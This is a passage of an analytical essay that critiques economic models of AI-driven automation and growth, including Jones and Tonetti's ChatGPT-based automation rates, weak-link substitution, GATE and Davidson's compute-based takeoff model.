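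That makes the steadiness harder to explain. Suppose that half of the remaining tasks are in industries that automate 4.2 percent of them a year, and the other half are in industries that automate 1.6 percent. The combined rate starts at 2.9 percent and falls to 2.2 percent after fifty years, although neither group has slowed down. By then, most of the tasks in the faster industries have been automated, so most of the remaining tasks are in the slower ones. If every industry had its own constant automation rate, the rate for the economy would decline in the same way. For it to stay level for 70 years, some industries have to speed up, as software did, while others run out of tasks. The theory doesn't guarantee that another industry will always speed up when needed, or that only one will do so at a time.

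### What could be wrong with the estimates

ChatGPT's retrospective judgements may make automation look smoother than it was. Industry histories usually record when a machine appeared and when it became standard, but seldom what fraction of plants used it in, say, 1967. Anyone using such sources to fill in a row of percentages for seven dates will tend to space them evenly, and the average of 100 such rows will be smoother still. Jones and Tonetti plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to calculate standard errors, but their March 2026 draft reports none. The prompts also need checking. The one for motor vehicles includes an instruction to consider "the fraction of farms" that have automated each task, presumably left over from the agriculture version. This may have done no harm, and a second run with a corrected prompt would show whether it did.

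Small errors in β affect the estimate of x more as β rises, because x is a fraction of the tasks not yet automated. The estimate of 1.7 percent a year since 2000 assumes that machines did 81 percent of tasks in 2023. If they did 83 percent, the rate was 2.2 percent, and if they did 79 percent, it was 1.3 percent. Either difference is three tasks in a list of 150. The estimate for the most recent period is therefore the least certain, though it is the most relevant to the future.

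The prompt also defines an automated task as one performed without human involvement, which conflicts with the model. Ploughing with a tractor is not automated under this definition, since somebody drives the tractor, but it is the model's standard example of capital taking over tilling. A figure such as 85 percent could mean that 85 percent of farms had no one tilling, or that machines did 85 percent of the tilling on every farm. The two readings could give quite different dates for the same invention.

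Jones and Tonetti have a good reason to weight all tasks equally, even though assembling engines matters more than fitting windscreen wipers. In their model, the terms for how productive people and machines are at a task already include its importance, so β should be a simple count. But that count depends on how one divides up the work. Suppose a list of 100 tasks matches the private business figures, with 33 automated in 1950 and 81 in 2023. Splitting each of the 19 tasks that people still do into two, for example by separating "management of the factory" into planning and supervision, would lengthen the list to 119 tasks. The automated share in 2023 would fall to 68 percent, and the automation rate since 1950 would drop from 1.7 to 1.1 percent, although nothing about the economy had changed. It seems quite likely that people divide familiar factory work more finely than management or care,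 which would bias x upwards.

Jones and Tonetti also deliberately leave new tasks out of their fixed list. When every task is essential, adding tasks to the model can easily reduce output, which would be an odd effect for an invention to have. They tried a version in which new goods bring new tasks, and report that it was much more complicated and gave many of the same predictions. Leaving out new tasks is a reasonable modelling choice, but it makes the list an incomplete measure of how much work is left for people, because it omits any tasks they have started doing since 1950.

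### What the growth figures allow

Published growth figures partially check x. As in the model of Aghion and colleagues, automation at a rate x raises labour productivity by x/(1 − σ) a year. Jones and Tonetti start from measured labour-augmenting productivity, which is output per unit of labour adjusted for changes in labour's share of income. It grew by 2.3 percent a year in private business. With x at 1.7 percent and σ at 0.3, automation accounts for 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 percentage points, of that growth. This leaves −0.1 points for all other sources of progress combined, including people getting better at the tasks they do and better products.

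TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year, so if the remainder is roughly zero, nearly all of this growth came from machines improving at tasks that were already automated. Because about 35 percent of income goes to machines, they must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did to contribute 1.2 or 1.3 points of growth. This gap is surprising, but less so given that the official figures already remove the effect of longer schooling. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better a graduate today would be than one in 1950 at inverting a matrix without a computer. For their projections they assume that people improve by 0.5 percent a year, so they must also assume that other productivity had been falling by 0.6 percent a year.

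The argument also assumes that the tasks machines take over use at least as much labour as the average task people still do. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that what is hard for people tends to be easy for machines, and vice versa. Tasks that are hard for people take many hours, so automating them first frees a lot of labour. In other cases, firms could plausibly have started with whatever was simplest to mechanise, even if it saved little labour. Researchers could test the assumption with records of hours by task, but Jones and Tonetti note that nobody has done so yet.

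They then ask how much growth the US would have lost if no more tasks had been automated after a given year, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. The tasks not yet automated would have held back output, so machines' share of income would have shrunk, almost to zero in private business, and further improvements in machines would have added less and less to growth.

| Sector (year in which automation stops) | Machines' lead over people in yearly productivity growth | The same lead if x is half as high | Share of TFP growth lost |
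|---|---|---|---|
| Private business (1950) | 3.6 points | 0.1 | 87% |
| Agriculture (1950) | 3.2 | 0.7 | 28% |
| Motor vehicles (1987) | 5.5 | 1.4 | 57% |
| Retail trade (1987) | 8.5 | 2.2 | 50% |
| Software (1987) | 3.8 | −1.0 | 50% |
| Computers (1987) | 9.5 | 2.0 | 20% |

The middle column is the most important for judging the paper. If ChatGPT's automation rate is twice the true rate, the lead of machines over people in private business almost disappears, and so does the case that automation drove growth. With a lead of 0.1 points, the same method would attribute at most 0.04 of the 1.2 points of TFP growth after 1950 to automation. The March draft leaves those cells blank in its table. Splitting up the remaining tasks, as in the example above, would lower x by about a third, which is two thirds of the way to halving it.

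The growth figures also limit how fast tasks could plausibly have been automated. With σ at 0.3, a rate of 1.6 percent alone would explain all 2.3 points of labour-augmenting growth. A higher rate would mean that people became worse at their tasks or that other productivity fell. At about 0.8 percent, machines would have improved no faster than people, and at lower rates they would have improved more slowly, which is hard to believe given the progress in microchips. The plausible range is therefore roughly 0.8 to 1.6 percent, and ChatGPT's estimate is just above it. Both limits are lower if newly automated tasks used more labour than average. The range also depends on σ: it is about 1.0 to 2.1 percent if σ is 0.1, and 0.6 to 1.2 percent if σ is 0.5.

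This supports ChatGPT's figures in one respect, since a true rate of 4 percent for the whole economy is very hard to reconcile with how slowly the US has grown. It is much weaker evidence about the lower end. At 0.8 percent a year, going from 19 to 1 percent would take almost 370 years instead of 173.

#### How the estimates changed between drafts

The January 2026 draft has the same automation rates as the March draft but different conclusions. In January, Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.5, which gave machines a lead of 6.2 points over people in private business. Stopping automation in 1950 would have removed 134 percent of TFP growth, so productivity would have fallen. With σ at 0.3, these figures became 3.6 points and 87 percent. Figures from outside this method are less precise. A summary of their February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), puts automation's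 contribution to past growth at "around half".

Lowering σ also made ChatGPT's rates easier to reconcile with the growth figures. With σ at 0.5, the remainder for people and other progress was negative in four of the six sectors, including −1.7 percent a year in software. With σ at 0.3, it was only slightly negative in two. This improvement came from changing σ, not from better evidence on automation. The January draft opened with a disclaimer calling its use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in the results, and the March version still relied on ChatGPT.

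A newer draft followed in May 2026. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a July blog post that disputes the paper's conclusions, cites a σ of 0.2 and an automation rate of about 2 percent a year. If those figures reflect the May draft, the lead of machines over people has probably fallen again, to between 2.2 points (the March draft's result at a σ of 0.1) and 3.6 points (its result at 0.3). The simulations in slides that Jones presented on 1 May also differ slightly from those in March.

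### Estimates from industry data alone

Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu (2024) found a way to estimate β without a list of tasks. Their paper, *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, extends the model of Aghion, Jones and Jones by letting machines improve at the tasks they already do. The central relation is that the capital share equals β divided by an index of how productive machines are (Hoover Institution slides, 2025). The share therefore stays stable if β and the index rise at the same rate. This can happen at any level of automation, whereas the earlier model produces steady growth only as β approaches one. It cannot continue forever, because β has a maximum and machines can keep improving.

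If automation and better machines are the only sources of productivity growth, an industry's capital share and output per worker are enough to calculate both. Benjamin Jones and Liu did this for US industry. Jones and Tonetti report that in manufacturing, the productivity of machines at a given task has grown little since 1960. Nearly all the progress would then have come from machines spreading to more tasks.

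This conflicts with the finding that machines improved 5.5 points a year faster than people in car manufacturing and 9.5 points faster in electronics. The disagreement comes from the automation rate, x, for which two careful attempts to describe the same industries imply values that differ by a factor of roughly three. In Jones and Tonetti's accounting, machines would have no lead over people in car manufacturing if x were about 0.8 percent a year, a third of ChatGPT's figure. In electronics, x would have to be about 1.5 percent instead of 4.2.

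Benjamin Jones and Liu assume that people's productivity at each task never changes and that growth comes only from automation and better machines, so their method would count a better car design or a better-run factory as one of the two. They also treat the capital share as a guide to technology, although it includes profits that may have other causes. Putting ChatGPT's automated shares and the capital shares for private business (35, 33, 33 and 42 percent in 1950, 1975, 2000 and 2023) into their relation gives an index of machine productivity that rises by 2.3 percent a year until 1975 and by 1.1 percent a year until 2000, then falls by 0.5 percent a year. Machines surely did not get worse after 2000, so either they took over more tasks in those years than ChatGPT found, or the capital share rose for reasons unrelated to automation. Jones and Tonetti avoid this result by assuming that machines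 are worse at tasks they have only just taken over, which is sensible but adds a curve that nobody has observed directly.

### Records made at the time

Contemporary records don't rely on hindsight, and the most detailed is the Hand and Machine Labor study. In the 1890s, the US Department of Labor recorded how workers made several hundred products by hand and by machine, including each operation and the time it took. The economic historians Jeremy Atack, Robert Margo and Paul Rhode turned these records into a dataset. In *Mechanization Takes Command?* (2022), they find that about half of the operations in machine production used steam or water power. Powered machinery explained only a quarter to a third of machine production's productivity advantage over hand production. The rest came from other changes, including a finer division of labour and larger volumes.

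This does not necessarily contradict ChatGPT's estimate that machines did only a third of private business tasks as late as 1950, since private business includes shops, farms and offices, and a powered machine in 1895 normally had a worker standing at it. Task models assume that either a person or a machine performs each task, but most of the mechanised operations of the 1890s were somewhere in between, and whether to call them automated is a matter of convention. The study also gives a reason to doubt Benjamin Jones and Liu's method of inferring automation from productivity, because most of the gain from moving work into factories came from reorganising it. The study cannot provide a yearly rate of automation, because it compares two ways of making a product and does not follow one industry through time.

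Weaving provides a better estimate of the rate of automation. James Bessen, an economist who has studied the American cotton mills, estimates that inventions eliminated about 98 percent of the labour needed per yard of coarse cloth over the nineteenth century. If this happened evenly, the labour per yard fell by 3.9 percent a year. That is an upper limit on the automation rate, because some of the saving came from looms running faster at work they already did. One of the most famous cases of automation was therefore no faster than ChatGPT's estimate for electronics manufacturing since 1987. The number of weavers nevertheless grew. Bessen's *Automation and Jobs* (2018) argues that this can happen when lower prices increase demand enough to outweigh the labour saved on each product.

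Bessen also traced what happened to the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 US census. By 2010 only one, the elevator operator, had disappeared mainly because of automation. Others vanished because people stopped wanting the service, as with boarding-house keepers, or because another technology made it obsolete, as with telegraph operators. This doesn't measure x, since a job can lose most of its tasks to machines and keep its name, but it is some evidence against a high β. If each occupation consisted of ten tasks and machines had taken over three quarters of all tasks at random, about 15 of the 270 occupations should have lost every task. With 20 tasks each, the expected number is about one. The census is therefore compatible with ChatGPT's estimates if jobs consist of many small tasks, or if they gain new tasks as they lose old ones.

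In *New Frontiers*, David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller (2024) compared job titles in census indexes over eight decades and found that about 60 percent of US workers in 2018 did kinds of work that did not exist in 1940. A task list that excludes everything newer than 1950 cannot cover much of this newer work.

A rough calculation shows how much new tasks might matter. Of the 100 tasks on the fixed list, people still do 19. If those 19 are only 40 percent of what people do now, people also do about 28 new tasks, and machines do 81 of 128 tasks, or 63 percent. The share of tasks that people do would then have fallen by about 0.8 percent a year since 1950, half as fast as on the fixed list. The calculation is rough because a new job title often describes a new combination of old tasks, as Korinek and Suh argue, and because machines do some of the new tasks too. Still,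 it suggests that counting new work would roughly halve x, a change that Jones and Tonetti include as a test of robustness.

### Steady progress or bursts

None of these records can rule out that automation came in bursts. The model of private business uses only four dates, so ten years of automation at 4 percent followed by fifteen years of none could give the same total as 25 years at 1.6 percent. The growth figures make bursts of that size unlikely for the economy as a whole. With σ at 0.3, automation would have added almost 6 points a year to labour productivity growth in the fast decade and nothing in the slow years. The US record contains no such swings, though slower investment could have spread out some of the gains. Milder variation would be much harder to detect. If x moved between 1.3 and 2 percent, growth would change by one point, and other causes produce changes at least that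 large.

Bursts of automation look normal within a single industry. Automation rates in software and retail changed greatly from one decade to the next, even in a dataset that probably smooths out such changes. A steady rate across the economy is therefore an average over many industries in different phases, and it should last as long as new technologies reach industries at different times. Steam power, electricity and computers each took decades to spread, and each was far more useful in some industries than in others.

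Critics reject the extrapolation mainly because they doubt that AI will spread in the same way. Bayesian Investor argues that machine learning became general enough about a decade ago for skills to carry over from one task to another, so the old pattern, in which each task in a long tail waits for its own special machine, no longer applies. The historical data cannot settle this, because they support a constant automation rate for a period in which no machine could do many different kinds of work. The data for the narrower sectors, apart from agriculture, end in 2017, and those for private business end in 2023, when most firms had barely begun to use language models.

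Extending the series by a few years would not help much in detecting a change in the automation rate. If the rate doubled in 2023, from 1.7 to 3.4 percent, machines would do 84.0 percent of tasks by 2028 instead of 82.5 percent, a difference of about two tasks in a list of 150.

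## Growth projections based on past automation

A model that projects growth from past automation has to explain why firms automate tasks. In the second half of their paper, Jones and Tonetti model research as the cause, in a loop they call a flywheel. Research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, firms use the better machines for more tasks, and the extra output funds more research.

### How the model works

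In the model, people spend a fixed share of output on research, which adds to a stock of ideas, Q:

yearly increase in Q = q × R^λ × Q^φ

Here R is research spending and q is a constant. Jones and Tonetti take λ = 1 and φ = −2 from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. A negative φ means new ideas get harder to find as ideas accumulate. With these values, research spending has to grow by 3 percent a year for the stock of ideas to grow by 1 percent a year.

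Ideas improve machines much more than they improve people. In the version based on US private business, a 1 percent increase in ideas makes machines about 4.1 percent more productive at the tasks they do, and people only 0.5 percent. Ideas grow by 1 percent a year at the start, so machine productivity initially grows 3.6 percentage points a year faster than human productivity, the same gap that Jones and Tonetti found in the historical data.

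In the model, firms automate tasks in order, starting with those at which machines compare best with people. As machines improve and wages rise, machines become cheaper than workers for the next task, and firms switch. People invest a fifth of output in new machines each year. Research uses the same goods as the rest of the economy, so automating production automates research at the same pace, and the model has no separate loop in which AI improves AI.

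This makes the automation rate, x, an outcome of the model, but the assumed shape of the queue determines much of the result. Towards the end of the queue, each halving of the tasks left to people requires the same proportional fall in the cost of machines relative to workers. If that cost falls at a steady pace, x is constant, as it is with Korinek and Suh's Pareto distribution. Jones and Tonetti's addition is that x rises when research and growth speed up.

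### Two versions of the future

Jones and Tonetti run the model at two speeds. The first continues the pattern of private business since 1950. The second assumes that machines throughout the economy outpace people by 9.5 percentage points a year, the gap Jones and Tonetti measured in electronics manufacturing. Both runs use the same queue and the same starting share of automated tasks, but x starts at 1.7 percent in the first and about 4 percent in the second.

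The table compares results from the March 2026 draft with those from the January draft and from slides that Jones presented in May. All the simulations start in 2020, and the last two columns compare income per person with a path of constant growth.

| Version | Growth in 2020 | Growth in 2040 | Growth in 2060 | Income in 2040 | Income in 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past patterns, January (σ = 0.5) | 1.4% | 1.8% | 2.4% | 4% higher | 19% higher |
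| Past patterns, March (σ = 0.3) | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 3% higher | 13% higher |
| Past patterns, May | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 4% higher | 15% higher |
| Computer industry, March (σ = 0.3) | 4.2% | 9.6% | Explosive | 2.4 times as high | Infinite |

In the introduction to the March draft, growth reaches 2.5 percent in 2075, but in the draft's chart it reaches that rate around 2060. The chart fits better with the 13 percent gain in income by 2060, which requires growth to average 2.3 percent over the 40 years.

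If AI continues past patterns, growth rises by only half a percentage point over four decades. Even that may overstate the flywheel's effect. In Jones and Tonetti's accounting, "other" productivity fell by 0.6 percent a year, and their simulations let this decline fade slowly to zero, which eventually adds at least 0.6 percentage points to growth for reasons unrelated to automation.

In the computer-industry version, growth passes 6 percent by 2030, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The interval of about 40 years matters more than the calendar dates, because the simulation already has growth at 4.2 percent in 2020, about twice the actual trend. If machines everywhere began to improve as fast as they do in the simulation in 2027, the same path would lead to infinite income in the late 2060s.

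### The last 3 percent of tasks

Both versions need an assumption about how far automation eventually goes, and Jones and Tonetti try three. In one, machines eventually do every task, the capital share rises to 100 percent and growth explodes. In another, people keep 3 percent of tasks permanently. Machine work becomes so plentiful that the capital share falls to zero, and growth settles at 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. In the baseline, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, and the capital share stays a little above a third.

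The three cases look the same for the next 75 years if automation follows past patterns. They differ only by a small constant added to or subtracted from the curve that ranks tasks, and this constant makes no visible difference until firms reach tasks at which machines are almost useless. Jones and Tonetti fitted the curve to years in which machines did between 33 and 81 percent of tasks, so their data cannot show whether the economy is heading for infinite income or for 0.5 percent growth.

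If progress matches the speed of the computer industry, the same uncertainty starts to matter within about 40 years. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people will probably keep doing for at least several decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. Whether growth explodes depends on whether people keep doing tasks like these permanently, and the past automation of welding and bookkeeping is poor evidence about that.

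### The strength of the feedback

In the baseline case, whether growth explodes depends on a single number, Φ. A 1 percent increase in total output leads to more research, better machines and wider automation, which in the long run raise output per person by Φ percent. The population in the model grows by 1 percent a year, which raises total output and so adds Φ percent to output per person. This raises total output again and adds another Φ² percent to output per person, and so on. If Φ is below one, each increase is smaller than the last, and long-run growth per person is Φ/(1 − Φ) percent a year. If Φ is above one, the increases get larger and growth explodes.

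Φ is 0.95 when based on past patterns and 2.06 in the computer-industry version. A value of 0.95 gives long-run growth of 19 percent a year, below the usual threshold for explosive growth but almost ten times today's rate. Growth rises toward 19 percent extremely slowly and is still only 2.9 percent in 2080.

Jones and Tonetti also give an approximation that uses measurable quantities:

Φ ≈ (rate at which people improve at their tasks + x/(1 − σ)) / growth of total output

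For private business, Φ is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or about 1. If ChatGPT's estimates of past automation are twice the true rate, x is 0.85 percent, Φ falls to about 0.6, and long-run growth is about 1.3 percent a year, lower than today. An overestimate of this size is realistic, because counting the new tasks that people have taken on since 1950 would roughly halve x.

| Automation rate x | Φ at σ = 0.2 | Φ at σ = 0.3 | Φ at σ = 0.5 |
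|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 1.7% | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 4% | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

The calculation for a halved x keeps everything else fixed, but if automation explains less of past growth, something else must explain more. In Jones and Tonetti's accounting, people and other progress would then have contributed 1.1 percent a year. If all of that came from people getting better at their tasks, and this improvement continued, Φ would be about 0.8 and long-run growth would be about 3.4 percent, still far below 19 percent.

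Small differences in Φ have large effects when it is near one. For private business, the approximation gives 0.98 instead of the exact 0.95, which would raise long-run growth from 19 to 41 percent. The exact figure also depends on the capital share settling at about 36 percent. Φ would reach one at a share of 38 percent, and the actual share in 2023 was 42 percent. The model therefore provides almost no evidence on whether growth will eventually explode if past patterns continue.

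Both drafts show little acceleration before 2060, even though changing σ from 0.5 to 0.3 reversed the long-run conclusion. This slow start is the paper's most robust result, provided that automation begins at its historical pace. In the January draft, Φ was 1.4, so growth exploded even when automation followed past patterns, yet income in 2060 was only 19 percent above trend. The number of years until income becomes infinite is roughly 1/((Φ − 1) × initial growth rate), which gives 178 years with the January numbers. For the computer-industry version, the formula gives 23 years, although the full simulation takes about 40.

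### How limiting are weak links?

The value of σ also determines how much an economy gains from very good machines. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 based on capital-labour estimates that range from 0.3 to 0.7. These estimates are upper bounds, so σ could be anywhere from zero to about 0.7.

Estimates of σ based on occupations vary more widely. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) set σ at 0.5, a value that goes back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and note that other estimates range from below one to above one. Charles Jones, a co-author, has therefore used 0.5 in January, 0.3 in March and 0.5 again in September. The September value is not quite comparable with the earlier two, because σ there also describes how well a contract review by AI replaces one by a person. Jones and Tonetti's model would treat the two reviews as perfect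 substitutes.

The most direct evidence for weak links is still the fall in computers' share of income from 4.3 to 3.0 percent since 2000. Computers surely kept spreading to new tasks in those years, which by itself would have raised their share, so the fall is good evidence that σ is below one.

The size of the fall is much weaker evidence about the exact value of σ. Suppose computing became ten times cheaper relative to everything else after 2000. If computers had done the same tasks throughout, a σ of 0.3 would have cut the share from 4.3 to 0.9 percent, and the actual drop to 3.0 percent would imply a σ of about 0.84. For σ to be 0.3, the tasks that computers do must have become about three and a half times as important. That increase is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

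#### What infinitely productive machines would add

Jones and Tonetti illustrate weak links by supposing that machines become infinitely productive at some group of tasks. If that group accounts for a share s of all costs, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

| Tasks at which machines become infinitely productive | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
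| Cognitive work (one third of costs) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Half of all costs | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 95% of costs | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 89 |

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US output, so unlimited free software would make the country 1 or 2 percent richer at a σ of 0.3 to 0.5. The choice of σ matters far more for the almost completely automated economy in the last row, where output rises 3.6-fold at a σ of 0.3 and 89-fold at 0.6. The capital-labour estimates do not exclude either value.

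Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) uses calculations of this kind to argue that growth will stay modest. In its example, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which is half of all inputs, and output rises by 19 percent. That matches the formula at σ = 0.2. At 0.3 the gain would be 35 percent, and at 0.5 output would double.

All these gains are also low because the formula leaves the inputs to the remaining tasks unchanged, as if accountants replaced by AI never worked again. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for the same kind of thought experiment, all the freed inputs move to the remaining tasks, which multiplies output by a further 1/(1 − s). At σ = 0.3, output then rises by 78 percent instead of 19 percent when machines take over tasks that make up a third of costs, and 72-fold instead of 3.6-fold when those tasks make up 95 percent. Few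 accountants could become good electricians within a year, so the lower figures are a better guide to the immediate effect. Over decades, as new workers train for different jobs, the higher figures seem closer to the truth.

### Whether AI will follow the old pattern

At either speed, Jones and Tonetti's simulations leave out machines that learn many different tasks at about the same time. In the computer-industry version, every machine improves faster, but firms still automate tasks one after another, in a pattern based on past automation. An AI system that could learn most of the remaining tasks would bring them closer together in cost to automate. A small further fall in costs would then lead firms to automate a large share of tasks at once.

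The blog Bayesian Investor expects something close to this. It forecasts that AI will be more productive than people by about 2030 at whichever tasks growth requires, mainly because general-purpose robots will arrive around the end of the decade. It puts growth at 30 percent or more by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest of Jones's simulations that it discusses. If machines went from doing 81 percent of private business tasks in 2023 to 99 percent in 2030, x would average 42 percent a year. That is ten times the rate in electronics manufacturing, the fastest sector Jones and Tonetti studied. It is also far above the 9 percent at which investment stops keeping pace with automation in Korinek and Suh's model, so firms would probably take years to build enough machines even if the robots worked.

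The blog attributes Jones's slow growth almost entirely to the low σ and very little to x, but in the values of Φ above, raising x from 1.7 to 4 percent increases Φ more than raising σ from 0.2 to 0.5. The blog is right that, within the model, σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links, because ideas improve machines at the same rate on every task. In a real economy, power plants may improve much more slowly than software, and σ would then determine how strongly energy limits everything else. Bayesian Investor expects energy to be such a limit.

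Coey (2026) makes several more technical criticisms of the January draft in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. One is that ideas in the model improve all tasks in the same fixed proportions, while firms have strong reasons to aim research at whichever tasks hold them back. This is true, but firms had the same reasons in the past, so the historical automation rate already includes some of the effect. The criticism would change the projection only if AI made research easier to aim or increased the rewards for doing so.

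Coey also proposes adding "digital workers", a stock of AI labour that grows through investment. The model already allows machines to replace people completely within a task, so adding another kind of machine would change little by itself. Digital workers would matter if they were good at a wide range of tasks from the start, which is again a claim about the shape of the queue. Another suggestion is that people and machines may work together on the remaining tasks. Better AI would then make people more productive at the tasks that limit output, and growth after partial automation would not have to fall to 0.5 percent.

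Coey's most damaging criticism concerns the research parameters. The values that Jones and Tonetti take from Bloom and colleagues describe decades when people did the research. AI could make earlier work easier to find and combine, which would raise φ. If φ rose from −2 to −1 and automation followed past patterns, Φ would be 1.4 instead of 0.95, and growth would eventually explode. By the rough formula, this would still take more than a century because growth starts at only 2 percent.

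A direct improvement in research would raise growth sooner. Jones and Tonetti tested this in January by making research 25 percent more productive from the start, a figure they acknowledge is arbitrary. Income in 2040 was 22 percent above trend instead of 4 percent, and growth was about a percentage point higher throughout the 20 years. The result suggests that the first two decades depend more on how much AI helps researchers than on the feedback the model calculates.

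Jones and Tonetti added the computer-industry version after the January draft. It partly addresses the criticism that projections based on past automation are too slow. Jones and Tonetti regard the two speeds as extremes and expect reality to be a mixture. Jones also responds more generally that weak links remain. For example, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which ones to invert.

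In his May slides, Jones notes that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 competition held by the US defence research agency DARPA. He expects AI to change the world more than the internet did, but over about 30 years instead of five. The example is good evidence that widespread use can come decades after a successful demonstration. It is weaker evidence against the critics, because engineers built those cars for a single task, and the dispute is about machines that can learn many tasks.

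Jones has also helped to model a much faster path. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Output is then 32 percent higher than it would be without AI and grows by 15 percent a year, even though σ is 0.5 and robots do not improve. Faster research adds less than 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030, because research still needs physical work that AI cannot do. Almost all of the growth comes from the assumed speed at which AI takes over cognitive tasks. The paper gives no probability for that speed, and growth would fade if it did not last.

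## Models that turn computing power into dates

Several forecasters of AI progress calculate the speed of automation from the growth of computing power. In their models, the automated share of tasks (β) depends on effective compute, which is the computing power used for AI multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. If a developer gets ten times as many chips, and its new algorithms need a fifth of the computation to reach the same result, its effective compute grows 50-fold. A forecast of effective compute, combined with an estimate of the share of tasks AI can do at each level of it, gives a timeline for automation.

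The share of tasks at each level depends on the distribution of task difficulty from Korinek and Suh's model. That distribution is much harder to measure than the growth of computing power.

### From a fifth of tasks to all of them

Tom Davidson set the pattern for these models in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* presents his model as a combination of two older ones, Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" framework and the task model of Aghion and colleagues. Cotra's framework uses the human brain to estimate how much computation it takes to train an AI with human abilities.

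Davidson estimates the effective compute needed to train a system that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and a system that could do all of them. His best guess is that the second needs 10,000 times as much as the first, and β follows a curve between the two points. During this period, AI speeds up its own development by taking over research tasks and attracting investment. With Davidson's preferred settings, AI could do every cognitive task by about 2040.

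The factor of 10,000 rests largely on analogies. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and tripling the size of an AI model and its training data takes about ten times as much computation. If chimpanzees could do less than a fifth of human cognitive tasks, a tenfold increase might be enough to go from a fifth of tasks to all of them. Another analogy suggests a larger increase. People have probably automated most of the mental work of 1700, using methods that brought them nowhere near automating the rest. AI could likewise do 20 percent of today's tasks by exploiting its speed and memory, and still be far from doing the others. Both analogies are reasonable, but neither is based on measurements of how difficult actual tasks are.

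The growth rate of effective compute matters just as much. At 2.5-fold a year, roughly the rate in the model's original settings, a 10,000-fold increase takes ten years. At 13-fold a year, the rate in a more recent model, it takes less than four. Davidson gave even odds that the step from 20 to 100 percent would take less than three years, and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than ten. These figures concern what AI could readily do. He expected actual use across the economy to take about ten years, because firms adopt technology slowly and workers and regulators may resist.

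### A planner with 25 trillion dollars

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, connected a similar curve to a full model of the economy in *GATE* (2025). Each task in GATE has a threshold of effective compute. Once the largest training run passes the threshold, AI can do the task at the lowest running cost. If the run falls somewhat short, AI can still do the task by computing for longer each time, which costs more. Beyond a limit, extra running time no longer helps. A developer therefore has to choose between training a bigger model, which makes difficult tasks cheaper, and running more copies of a smaller one.

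The amount of effective compute at which AI can do every task comes from comparisons with the brain, as in Davidson's model, and users can change it. The model determines investment through an imaginary planner with perfect foresight, who divides the world's output each year between consumption, chips, research on chips and algorithms, and ordinary capital to maximize the present value of consumption. More investment buys more effective compute, which automates more tasks and raises output, and the higher output pays for further investment. With median parameters, AI becomes able to do every task in 2034.

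In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that, under the default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and passes 30 percent a year when AI can do 50 to 70 percent. The default elasticity of substitution (σ) is about 0.6, twice the value that Jones and Tonetti use, but Potlogea and Ho report that growth typically still accelerates greatly at much lower values.

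This growth could not last if automation stopped at 30 percent of tasks. When σ is 0.6 and people move freely to the remaining tasks, unlimited AI work on that 30 percent raises the economy's total labour input about 2.5-fold, enough for five years of growth at 20 percent. The economy in GATE keeps growing because β keeps rising, so the date when AI masters the next tasks matters as much as the growth rate at 30 percent automation.

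GATE's first predictions have already failed. The planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24 percent of world output. Potlogea and Ho contrast this with commitments of about $500 billion, such as OpenAI's Stargate project. On the default path, the world economy also grows by 23 percent in 2027, which they consider "extremely unlikely". The planner spends so much because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI could do all of their work, having it a year earlier would be worth a large part of that sum.

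Epoch AI's model includes three optional assumptions that can slow investment or growth. One makes developers ignore most of the benefits that their research brings to others, and by itself it barely changes investment in 2025. Another makes investors expect a 50 percent chance that AI will never automate more than 30 percent of tasks. Together these two lower investment to about 15 percent of world output, still roughly 30 times the Stargate commitment. The third prevents workers from changing tasks. With all three, growth is 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

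Potlogea and Ho conclude that the world may be investing too little in AI, although they accept that GATE could be wrong in ways that investors can see. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because the planner knows exactly how much automation each dollar will buy and no investor does. Either way, the planner's spending is at least 50 times what companies had committed, so the resulting path is a poor guide to dates. Even if actual spending grew 2.5-fold every year, it would take more than four years to reach the planner's first-year budget.

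The failure also weakens the results for growth at a given level of automation, because that growth depends on a huge number of AI workers paid for by the same unrealistic investment. Potlogea and Ho leave the brakes off by default because they don't want to force the model towards a particular answer. That is defensible for exploring what could happen, but it makes the default run a benchmark rather than a forecast.

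### Replacing the programmers first

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, models a leading AI company instead of the whole economy. The model's main milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Later stages cover "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, and how AI improves AI after people are no longer needed.

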